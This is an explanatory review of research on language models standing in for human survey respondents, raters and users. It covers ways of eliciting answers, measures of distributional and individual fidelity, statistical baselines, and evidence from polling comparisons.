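# Simulating human preferences and judgments with language models

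## What is a simulated respondent, rater or user?

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers questions in place of a particular person or a member of some group. Researchers and companies give these models surveys or run experiments on them, and use the answers as a substitute for human data. A simulated rater is a model that labels material or judges which of two texts people would prefer, and a simulated user is one that takes the human's part in a conversation with an AI system being tested.

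### What the model stands in for

Many of these simulations start from a persona, a description of a person placed before the question in the prompt. It may be four demographic facts or a long biography. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* gives an example from an American dietary survey. The prompt puts the model in the role of a survey participant, supplies a demographic profile, and asks for everything the participant ate and drank in the past 24 hours. The sample output lists sweet tea, grilled chicken, an apple and brown rice, each with a weight in grams.

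Six uses come up again and again, and each would replace a different kind of human data.

| Use | Task for the model | Human data it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon sampling (the name comes from Argyle and colleagues, 2023) | Answer survey questions as each member of a sample of personas | Answers from a survey sample |
| Simulated participant | Respond to the materials of an experiment under each condition | Responses of recruited participants in treatment and control groups |
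| Digital twin | Answer new questions as one real person, given that person's earlier answers or interview | Further answers from the same person |
| Labeler | Sort texts or other items into categories | Labels from crowd workers, research assistants or experts |
| AI judge | Score an output, or pick the better of two | Ratings and comparisons from human raters |
| Simulated user | Play the human side of a conversation | Conversations with real users or paid testers |

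These categories are not sharply separated in practice. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) examines studies in which models replace poll respondents, shoppers stating what they would pay, subjects in experiments on bias, and software contributors in focus groups and interviews.

These uses should still be kept separate, because success means something different in each. A silicon sample can succeed if its totals match the population's, even when no single simulated answer matches anybody's, but a digital twin has to match one person. The gap between those two goals is large in Gligorić's dietary data, where women in their late sixties with the same weight band, ethnicity and lack of a special diet eat very different amounts, and a model given only that profile cannot distinguish them. An experiment measures the difference between conditions, so a simulation could get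 every average wrong by the same amount and still be useful. Labels can often be checked against a correct answer, or at least an expert's, whereas a preference has no standard beyond what people choose. A simulated user has to stay in character over many turns, where one unnatural reply changes the rest of the conversation.

### Why people simulate

Studies of people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, the social scientist Jacy Anthis says in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025). Gligorić estimates that a four-week survey costs $20,000. With simulated respondents, a survey designer can compare several wordings of a question about eating fruit in an afternoon and give only the best one to real people. Researchers may also be able to simulate people who are hard to recruit, and they can run tests that could hurt real participants, such as trying an unproven counseling chatbot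 on somebody in crisis.

How much money simulation saves depends on how many human answers the study still needs. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) works through an example with assumed prices of $8 per human participant and $0.002 per model response. An experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups costs $16,000. The simulated version uses 3,246 model responses instead of 2,000 human ones, to allow for the model's error, and these cost about $6.50. But it also needs 500 people to calibrate the model, which adds $4,000 and brings the total to about $4,006, roughly 75% less than the original experiment. The design is invalid if the final check against human data fails.

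Richer simulations can cost more per response than in the example. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), where many prompts included detailed profiles, each prediction cost about $0.15 to $0.40. At $0.40 each, the example's 3,246 responses would cost about $1,300, still well below the $4,000 for people.

### How a language model comes to answer like a person

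A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The model gives each token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the program picks that token with probability proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. When *T* is near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token, and raising *T* makes it pick other tokens more often.

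Developers first train the model only to predict text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. To predict text well, the model has to learn something about what different kinds of people write. For example, if an interview participant says she is a Democrat and the interviewer then asks about her household finances, the model will predict her answer better if it has learned how Democrats tend to talk about money. Diaries, product reviews, forum arguments and published polls all contain this kind of information. But people who write little contribute little of it, and what others write about a group may be a stereotype.

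*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes this first stage as learning to simulate many different characters, drawn from real people and fictional figures in the training text. Under this model, further training then brings out and refines one of those characters, the helpful Assistant that chatbot users meet.

That further training produces a post-trained model. It usually begins with written examples of instructions and good responses, and goes on to human preference judgments. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many such picks train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score *r*. A common recipe sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

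1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

and adjusts the scores until the formula fits the picks as well as it can. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. The developers then have the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and change the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves.

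An AI judge replaces the person who compares answers, so its errors can pass into the reward model and then into the finished system. Training with a reward model also matters for simulated respondents, because it favors the answer that scores best. That is sensible for an assistant, but a population gives many different answers to a survey question.

### Three ways to get an answer

One question in the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values around the world, is "How important is family in your life?" The options are A (very important), B (rather important), C (not very important) and D (not at all important). The persona is a typical respondent from Mongolia. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) uses this question to show the format of two kinds of output. Its figures are made up, but they can illustrate all three methods.

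To get *option probabilities*, the researcher ends the prompt where the answer letter should come and reads the probability the model gives each letter, without letting it write anything. In the illustration, these are 21% for A, 65% for B, 10% for C and 4% for D.

In *repeated sampling*, the researcher calls the model many times, gets one answer per call, and counts the answers. With the probabilities above, a hundred calls would yield about 65 Bs at a temperature of 1 and 100 Bs at a temperature of zero. Silicon sampling usually makes one call for each of many personas.

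To get a *stated distribution*, the researcher asks the model to write what percentage of the group would choose each option. In the illustration, the model writes 40% for A, 35% for B, 15% for C and 10% for D.

Given the same question and persona, the same model's top answer is "rather important" by one method and "very important" by another. The total variation distance between the two distributions, a common measure of the gap, is 0.30, which means 30% of the answers would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

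Each method has practical limits. Some providers restrict access to option probabilities; OpenAI's interface, for instance, returns only the 20 most probable tokens. These probabilities are misleading when the model would have started its answer with "My answer is" instead of a letter, and they can reflect a habit of favoring option A. They also don't work for answers longer than one token, such as airport codes, or for questions that let people tick several boxes. Repeated sampling handles free text, but someone has to sort the replies, and measuring how often rare answers occur takes a great many calls. A stated distribution takes one call but describes only the group, without simulating individual respondents.

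*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variants of these methods on political surveys from the United States and Germany, using 32 million simulated responses from ten open models. Distributions stated by the model consistently came closest to the answers of human subgroups. Forcing the model to choose one valid option was the best method overall for predicting an individual's answer. Letting the model reason in writing first didn't consistently improve the results.

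### Where the three ways part

The disagreement in the illustration is common. Liu and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 and 2025 on the World Values Survey and found that the option with the highest probability differed from the option with the largest stated share on 37% of questions. Neither method was much better than the other at finding the most popular human answer, but they differed in how widely they spread answers across the options. On a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split), human answers averaged 0.77, option probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51, and stated distributions between 0.83 and 0.87.

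Stated distributions therefore err toward too much variety, which can make them look more accurate than they are. One of the models seemed to match Mongolia better than almost any of the other 65 countries and regions, although its training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly, so an evenly spread prediction scores well whatever the model has learned about Mongolia.

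In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a sharper test that doesn't involve opinions. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave almost exactly 70% and 30%.

The fault was already present in the option probabilities. With the instruction in the prompt, the score for A exceeded the score for B by 14.75, which means odds of about 2.5 million to one at a temperature of 1. Without the instruction the lead was 6.5, so asking for a mixture made the model more one-sided. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature *T* where 14.75/*T* = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, or about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

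Survey theory treats a person's answer as partly random, since the same person may answer differently if asked again. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that evaluations of silicon samples apply this assumption to the model, treating each call as a random draw from the people who fit the persona. Jang and colleagues found evidence against this assumption when they put real survey questions to GPT-4o 50 times for each of 100 pairs of persona and question. In 57 pairs, the answer never changed. Over 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, answers pooled from 100 personas differed from the human distribution by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.22 for a single distribution stated by the model.

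Some newer models did better at the 70/30 task. GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer in 77% of calls, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. When asked for a list of 20 answers at once, all five of the other models that Jang and colleagues tried came within 0.05 of the target on every task. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had used lists of 30 answers as a sampling method, but such a list is closer to a description of the distribution than to a set of samples. GPT-4o's lists put the answers in nearly the same order each time, which independent draws would not do.

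Post-training accounts for much of the collapse. Jang and colleagues tracked the open model OLMo 2 through training and measured how far its repeated answers differed from a set of target distributions. The average gap was already 0.24 for the base model, and it rose to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference training, and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

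In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found the same split with opinion questions. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions that Pew had asked in 2019. When the models gave free-text interview answers, which another language model sorted into the survey's categories, the base models missed the human distribution by 0.25 to 0.27 and the post-trained ones by 0.37 to 0.46. When the models stated the distribution directly, the post-trained version was closer in two of the three pairs. The base models' lead in the interviews deserves some caution, since an even spread across the options would have missed by 0.27, though they clearly beat an even spread on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Grief-Albert and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that a post-trained model plays an Assistant who in turn plays,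 for example, a Democrat, and that this extra step reduces the variety of answers. They allow that post-training may simply narrow the output.

Asking a model for the distribution of answers does not always work better than pooling its individual answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) is a set of tests drawn from behavioral science. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data about human behavior, ranked second on it when researchers pooled its individual answers and last when they asked it for the distribution.

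To estimate a population total, it is usually better to ask a general-purpose post-trained model to state the distribution. Simulations that need separate people cannot use this method. As a partial remedy for them, Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and reworded the question from call to call, which cut GPT-4o's average error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36.

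## How can one tell whether a simulation is faithful?

The errors of 0.46 and 0.36 on the Pew questions measure only how far the simulated percentages are from the real ones. A simulation could get those percentages right and still produce combinations of answers that real people rarely give. Researchers therefore use several measures of fidelity, some much stricter than others, and a simulation that does well on one often does badly on another.

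### Averages, distributions and individuals

The loosest measure is the error in the average, which is the simulated mean minus the human mean. If half a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, a simulation in which everyone answers 3 has no error by this measure.

Comparing the full distributions catches that mistake. The total variation distance between a human distribution *P* and a simulated distribution *Q* is half the sum of the differences between their shares:

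TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*pₖ* − *qₖ*|

This formula treats every pair of options as equally different, which is a drawback when the options have an order. The 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, takes account of how far answers have to move as well as how many. For *K* ordered options it is

W(*P*, *Q*) = Σ |*F*<sub>P</sub>(*k*) − *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*k*)|, for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1

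where *F*(*k*) is the share of people who choose option *k* or an earlier one. Suppose a simulator wrongly moves 20% of a population from "strongly agree" to "agree" on a four-option scale. Both distances are 0.20. If it moves the same people to "strongly disagree", the total variation distance is still 0.20, but the Wasserstein distance rises to 0.60. Dividing by *K* − 1 puts the result between 0 and 1.

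The ratio of standard deviations, simulated over human, shows whether simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do, with 1 meaning equal spread. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) reports this ratio for the Eurobarometer, a survey of the European Union's member states. The study gave four models the profiles of 10,935 people surveyed in 2024 and had each model answer five questions about AI and digital technology as each person. On the combined score, the ratio was 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.78 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.85 for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.33 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok's answers varied more than the human answers, and they also had the largest error in the average and lay farthest from the human distribution.

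None of these measures requires knowing which simulated answer belongs to which person. Correlation across people is stricter, because it pairs each simulated answer with the same person's real one. It still ignores a constant error, so a simulator that rates everybody one point too high can reach a correlation of 1. In the Eurobarometer test, the four models reached correlations of only 0.37 to 0.40.

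### Why accuracy and a faithful distribution pull apart

A simulator that predicts individual answers as accurately as possible can still misrepresent the group's distribution of answers. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes to a question and 40% answers no, and the simulator has no information that distinguishes one member from another. If it always answers yes, it is right for 60% of people but reports a split of 100/0. If it answers yes at random 60% of the time, it reports a split of about 60/40 but is right, on average, for only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of people. No simulator with this information can average more than 60% accuracy, and reaching 60% requires giving everyone the same answer.

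The same conflict arises with numerical scales. If *X* is what the profile reveals about a person and *Y* is the person's answer, the variance of the answers splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) + E[Var(*Y*|*X*)]

Answers vary both between people with different profiles and among people with the same profile. The guess with the smallest squared error is the average answer for each profile, which leaves out the second kind of variation. For an ideal predictor that gives these averages, the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers equals the correlation between predictions and answers. A random forest, a standard statistical learning method, came close to this pattern when D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained it on the Eurobarometer answers, with a correlation of 0.52 and a ratio of 0.48. Good individual predictions therefore have a narrow spread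 when profiles explain little of the variation in answers.

Their language models also show this trade-off. Claude had the lowest squared error for individuals (0.29, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini), but GPT-4.1 mini's answers were much closer to the human distribution, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.12 compared with Claude's 0.22. Richer profiles should reduce the trade-off because they leave less variation unexplained.

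### Ceilings and baselines

People don't always give the same answer twice. If 80% of them repeat their answer when asked again two weeks later, a simulator that matches 60% of the first answers has reached 0.60 / 0.80 = 75% of the people's own consistency. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a project that scored digital twins of 1,052 Americans relative to the participants' own consistency.

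Researchers can also test whether a simulated person answers consistently. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) asks a simulated person the same question twice, correlates the two answers, and divides the result by the human test-retest correlation. Some of the human data came from interviews two years apart, when many people would have changed their minds. The human correlation is therefore a lower bound on how reliably people answer, and the ratio overstates the simulation's consistency relative to theirs. The study also rewords the questions, because a model can easily give consistent answers to identical prompts.

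Even a good simulation can't be expected to reproduce a human distribution exactly, because two samples of the same population never match exactly. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) repeatedly split 85 people's scores on a psychological scale into random halves. With scores ranging from 0 to 1, the halves differed by an average Wasserstein distance of 0.05, so a simulation that missed by 0.05 would match the human distribution as well as another small group of people would.

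A high score doesn't necessarily show that a simulation is faithful. If 80% of people answer yes to a question and 90% repeat their answer later, a program that always answers yes scores 0.80 / 0.90 = 89% of the ceiling. A baseline shows how much of a score such a simple method could reach. The easiest baselines to beat are random answers and an even split across the options. Harder ones give everyone the population's average or most common answer, use the usual answer of people with the same demographics, or fit a statistical model to real answers.

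*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with several of these baselines. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, the best model predicted 58.9% of individual answers, the same as a table of the most common answer for each demographic profile, built from other respondents' answers. Logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table predicted 38.8% and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 27.7%. Giving credit for near misses didn't close the gap. Yet Claude's stated distributions were close to the human ones on both surveys, so a report that gave only the distributions would have looked reassuring.

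Simple statistical methods can also match language models on whole psychological questionnaires. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave each of 37 models a combined score for how well its answers reproduced the statistical properties of human answers. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, which generates answers with the right percentages for each question and the right correlation between each pair of questions, scored 0.82 after being fitted to other respondents. Real answers from the same people scored 0.89. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), three recent models did not always predict missing answers better than a method based on how similar the questions are in meaning.

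Many evaluations omit comparisons with a baseline. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.70 to 0.73 and concedes that they cannot be judged without one.

Another baseline for silicon samples is to ask the model for the percentages directly, without using personas. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tried this at the company Minds AI Labs on survey questions that let people tick several boxes. Panels of up to 500 simulated respondents missed the published percentages by 12.4 points on average, while the direct question missed by 6.3 and was more accurate in all nine comparisons. A simulation that asked each persona for the probability of ticking each box had a slightly lower average error, 5.3 points, but beat the direct question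 in only four of the nine. Matching published percentages therefore can't show that the simulated individuals are realistic, since a method that simulates no individuals can do the same.

### Whole respondents

People's answers to different questions are often related. For example, somebody who trusts the courts is more likely to trust the police. A simulated sample could match the percentage of people giving each answer but miss these relationships. Researchers usually check for this by calculating the correlations among questions in the human data and in the simulated data, then comparing the two sets. For answers without a numerical order, they use Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

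Some summaries of these correlations do not reveal the problem. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested a score based on how answers to different questions vary together across demographic groups. They created artificial respondents by drawing the answer to each question independently from the human percentages in each group. Within each group, a respondent's answers were therefore unrelated to one another, yet the sample scored 0.994 on American data from the World Values Survey, almost the same as the 0.995 that two halves of the human sample scored against each other.

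Kumagae, who works at the Japanese advertising group Hakuhodo DY Holdings, and Kaneko proposed a stricter test in October 2026, the respondent coverage gap. It treats a person's answers to all the questions as one point, and the distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. For every human respondent, the researcher finds the nearest simulated respondent and takes the 95th percentile of those distances, which focuses on the people whom the simulation covers worst. Dividing by the same figure among humans gives

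RCG = *d*₉₅(human to nearest simulated) / *d*₉₅(human to nearest other human)

A coverage gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers people as well as another human sample would. The off-support ratio uses the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest human. If this ratio is below 1 and the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated people cluster around typical profiles and leave others uncovered. If the ratio is above 1, some simulated people have combinations of answers unlike any real respondent's.

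Kumagae and Kaneko tested GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and four open models on the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They gave the models up to eight demographic attributes and had them simulate 100 respondents per combination, each answering 100 questions. The table gives the coverage gap for these models and for three statistical methods.

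| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Mixture of two types of respondent | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent draws from human percentages | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models, main settings | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| Same models, percentages corrected with human data | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |

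Under the main settings, all six models did worse than independent draws. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the statistical methods were fitted to the same respondents they were scored on. In the more informative last row, the models also had the right percentages and did better than independent draws. This suggests that they capture something about which answers go together, though less than a simple copula does.

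Several changes narrowed the gap. The main prompts included up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers. Including all of them helped every model on both surveys, and brought Gemma 4 12B below independent draws on the World Values Survey and Llama 3.3 70B below them on the Election Studies. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 nano, and on the Election Studies the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came in below independent draws, by margins too small to mean much. With 10,000 respondents per group instead of 100, three open models were still between 1.09 and 1.13. No setting beat the copula. The simulations used ordinary prompts, without long biographies or special training, so richer simulations might do better.

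### Scores for groups and populations

A simulation can also match a population's totals while getting its groups wrong. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, illustrate this with three imaginary models whose pooled answers are all identical to the survey's. One gives every group the same answers, one exaggerates the differences between groups, and one has differences of the right size but between the wrong groups. Their Population Fidelity Score, from September 2026, has three parts:

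- Accuracy is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each group's simulated and real answers.
- Adaptability compares how far apart the groups are. If *A* is the median distance between simulated groups divided by the median distance between real ones, the score is the smaller of *A* and 1/*A*.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the simulated and real distances for every pair of groups, with negative values set to zero.

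The overall score is the cube root of their product, so a zero on any part makes the whole score zero.

da Silva and colleagues tried the score on four World Values Survey questions, with up to 687 groups from five countries. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting answers, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure only 0.06. Giving every group the survey's average distribution matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164. Some of the weakness in structure may come from the survey itself, since small groups give noisy percentages and even a perfect simulator would not reproduce the noise.

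Chen and colleagues use a simpler check that examines one demographic attribute at a time. For both the model and real people, they calculate η², the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, and then subtract the human figure from the model's. A positive result for political views, for example, means that those views explain more of the variation in simulated answers than in real ones.

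SimBench is broader and covers many kinds of behavior. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model has to predict the distribution of a group's answers, and the score compares its error with that of an even split *U*:

*S* = 100 × (1 − TV(*P*, *Q*) / TV(*P*, *U*))

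A perfect prediction scores 100 and a prediction of an even split scores 0. In the 60/40 example, the even split misses by 0.10. A prediction of 65/35 misses by half as much, so it scores 50. The simulator that always says yes misses by 0.40 and scores −300. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average error across the whole dataset, because its error on a single question is zero when people split evenly.

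Among the 45 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5 each. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning made little difference. The leading models did best on ordinary opinion questions and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas, and their scores often fell below zero on questions about conspiracy beliefs or manipulative personality traits. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed and lowered them where opinion was most divided.

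More recent models may do considerably better, but the newest results come from other tests. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports on Chiron, a model built for this purpose. On 15 social science studies excluded from its training, its average error in predicting the distribution of answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for four other models. These errors can't be compared with SimBench scores because the scales differ.

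### Answers the model may have seen

Most tests use published surveys, and a model may have read the results during training. It could then do well by recalling that 22% of Americans had visited an emergency room, but do badly on a new question. Hu and colleagues argue that asking for a group's distribution of answers largely avoids this problem. That is doubtful for well-known surveys, because their published tables contain those distributions.

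Doudkin could not settle whether the models were recalling published figures. They would not recite the tables, but they might still have adjusted a remembered figure. The study therefore also used unpublished percentages for three narrow combinations of gender, age, region and education. The national figures were off by 7 points on average for these groups, and neither the simulated panels nor the direct question did better. The models' advantage disappeared on these unpublished figures, though three groups are too few to prove much.

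A cleaner solution is to record predictions before the human answers exist or become public. An election held after a model's training can serve this purpose. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses a preregistered prospective test and cites the Silicon Sample Benchmark, which collects predictions of a very large experiment's results before they are released.

### The analyst's freedom

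Anyone who runs a simulation has to choose a model, a temperature, a prompt format and the facts to include about each person. Cummins tested how much these choices matter with 252 defensible configurations. Each simulated the same 85 people on two scales, one measuring the belief that people get what they deserve and the other comparing gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. Among the real people, scores on the two scales correlated at 0.26, with a wide 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.45 because the sample was small. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, far beyond that interval in both directions.

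Small changes in the setup changed the simulated correlation between the scales. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with detailed demographics and one question per prompt, came closest with 0.24. The same setup gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Configurations that ranked people well on the scales were, if anything, slightly worse at recovering the correlation between them, so no single setup was best overall.

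Cummins then repeated a test from the 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues that popularized silicon sampling. The original test compared the associations among survey variables, such as party, ideology and church attendance, in real and simulated data, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the original respondents. Among the 53 that produced enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. A researcher who ran only one configuration could have concluded that the method works well or that it hardly works, depending on which one they chose.

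Cummins recommends naming the intended use and the measure of success in advance, reporting results for all plausible configurations, and splitting the human data in two, with one part used to choose the settings and the other to test them. Splitting the data requires a reasonably large sample. With half of the 85 people, the best configuration matched the human correlation to within 0.003, but it missed by 0.38 on the other half. With half of the 500, the best configuration's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

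### Fidelity for a stated use

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues choose the measure to fit the use. They recommend checking individual predictions for filling in a person's missing answers, the distribution of answers for showing how opinion is spread, and relationships, such as differences by age or country, when the analysis will study them. They do not combine the results into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and a good result could hide a bad one.

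The Population Fidelity Score avoids the second problem because a failure on any one part lowers the overall score, but it still assumes the user needs all three parts. A simulation that gives every group the survey's average answers scores zero, even though it would serve someone who wants only a national total as well as any simulation could.

*Plausible but Not Valid* accepts using language models to guess the direction of an effect before a pilot study. To work out how many participants a study needs, it recommends a statistical method such as the copula, which is cheaper and more accurate. It does not support replacing a human sample with any of the 37 models.

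## Can models reproduce what the public says in surveys?

Simulated samples have come within two to four percentage points of real polls on questions that pollsters ask often, such as whether Americans approve of Donald Trump's performance as president. Similar methods have missed by more than ten points on newer or less prominent questions. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace surveys, because simulation does best on questions that real polls have already answered.

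### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues began in 2023 with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. They took the records of thousands of people who had answered the American National Election Studies, turned each into a short backstory with facts such as age, race, party and ideology, and had the model fill in the person's vote. They were looking for what they called algorithmic fidelity. A model with this property doesn't have a single set of opinions; given the right backstory, it can produce the answers of many different groups. They proposed four criteria:

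- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can work out the main facts of the backstory from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the backstory in content, tone and form.
- Ideas, demographics and behavior go together in the answers as they do in human data.

GPT-3's votes matched the respondents' actual votes about 90% of the time. The backstories included party, and most American partisans vote for their own party's candidate, so a rule that simply followed party would also have scored well. The fourth criterion is harder to meet, and the evidence for it was the correlation of 0.72, which Cummins later reduced to as low as 0.23 by changing the settings.

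In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked models questions from Pew's surveys, with and without a persona, and compared the answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. The models' answers were about as far from the public's as Democrats' answers are from Republicans' on climate change, and assigning a persona did not close the gap. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left. The models also reflected the views of certain groups poorly, including widowed people and those over 65.

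Bisbee and colleagues (2024) then ran a much larger test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave it the profiles of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 election surveys, including each person's party, ideology and interest in politics. The model rated 16 groups, among them Muslims, immigrants and the Republican Party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They simulated each person 30 times, which produced about 3.6 million ratings.

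The overall averages looked fairly good. Every one fell within a standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient standard, and the groups came out in much the same order. But the simulated ratings varied far less than the human ones, and this would badly mislead anyone who used them to plan a study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the gap between partisans' feelings toward their own party and the other one has grown since 2012. The number of people needed is roughly

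*n* ≈ ((1.96 + 2.33) × *σ*/*δ*)²

where *δ* is the change to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gap. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 99% chance of detecting the change. The human data have a change of 7.8 points and a standard deviation of 31.4, so the study needs about 300 partisans. The simulated data have a larger change, 12.5, and a standard deviation of only 16.1, and from these Bisbee and colleagues calculated that 33 partisans would be enough. With 33 real people, the study would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding the change.

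The simulated relationships between characteristics and opinions were also unreliable. Bisbee and colleagues used regression to estimate how each characteristic, such as age or income, relates to each rating when the other characteristics are held constant. In 48% of cases, the simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. A political scientist using the simulated data could therefore conclude that a group feels warmer toward immigrants than other people do when it feels cooler.

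Their results also changed over time. The same prompt produced a different distribution of ratings in July 2023 than it had in April, before OpenAI updated the model. A researcher who depends on a company's model may therefore be unable to repeat an earlier simulation. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

Much of the later evidence comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), its first test, found average errors of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Newer models weren't necessarily better. Verasight (2025) got its best results from GPT-4o mini, ahead of o3 and GPT-5.

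Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). This difference hardly matters for a question about Trump's approval, but it could matter a great deal for one about an obscure bill, where the share of people with no opinion may be the most important result.

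Errors were larger for demographic subgroups than for the totals. Morris found an average subgroup error of 8 points, and Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later found 10, with errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups. Sampling error in the human survey can explain part of a 30-point error, because a subgroup with only 30 respondents has a margin of error of about 18 points. It doesn't explain the average error or, if the survey included enough Black respondents, the 15-point error on their disapproval of Trump.

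Verasight later tested several improvements. For *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, it had GPT-5 reason in writing before answering and added data about voters, but neither change reliably helped, and the simulation missed by 11.3 points on attitudes toward immigration. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns copied four approaches popular in the industry. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate people would vote for in their congressional district. Its errors reached 12.8 points on questions that were new or had attracted little attention. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not improve the answers, and some of these changes made them worse.

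The good results on familiar questions probably have at least two causes. Published polls on the president's approval are common in the training text, so a model may have learned roughly what the answer is. Approval also follows party closely, so a simulation with the right mix of Democrats and Republicans will come close to the right total even if it captures little else about the people in it. Neither advantage helps much on a new question that doesn't divide people by party.

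Adding simulated respondents does little to reduce the error. With a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error on a percentage near 50% is about 98/√*n* points, so increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 cuts it from 4.4 points to 1.4. When Morris and colleagues made the same increase in simulated respondents, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The respondents all came from the same model and shared its mistakes, so a larger sample made the estimate more precise without correcting those mistakes.

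The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that conducts its own large surveys, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) compared high-quality opinion polls with synthetic surveys built from digital twins, and found the twins poor at estimating public opinion. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reported that the twins also made some answers look nearly universal when people actually disagreed. We would expect this if a model gives each twin the most likely answer for its profile, and that answer is the same for almost every profile.

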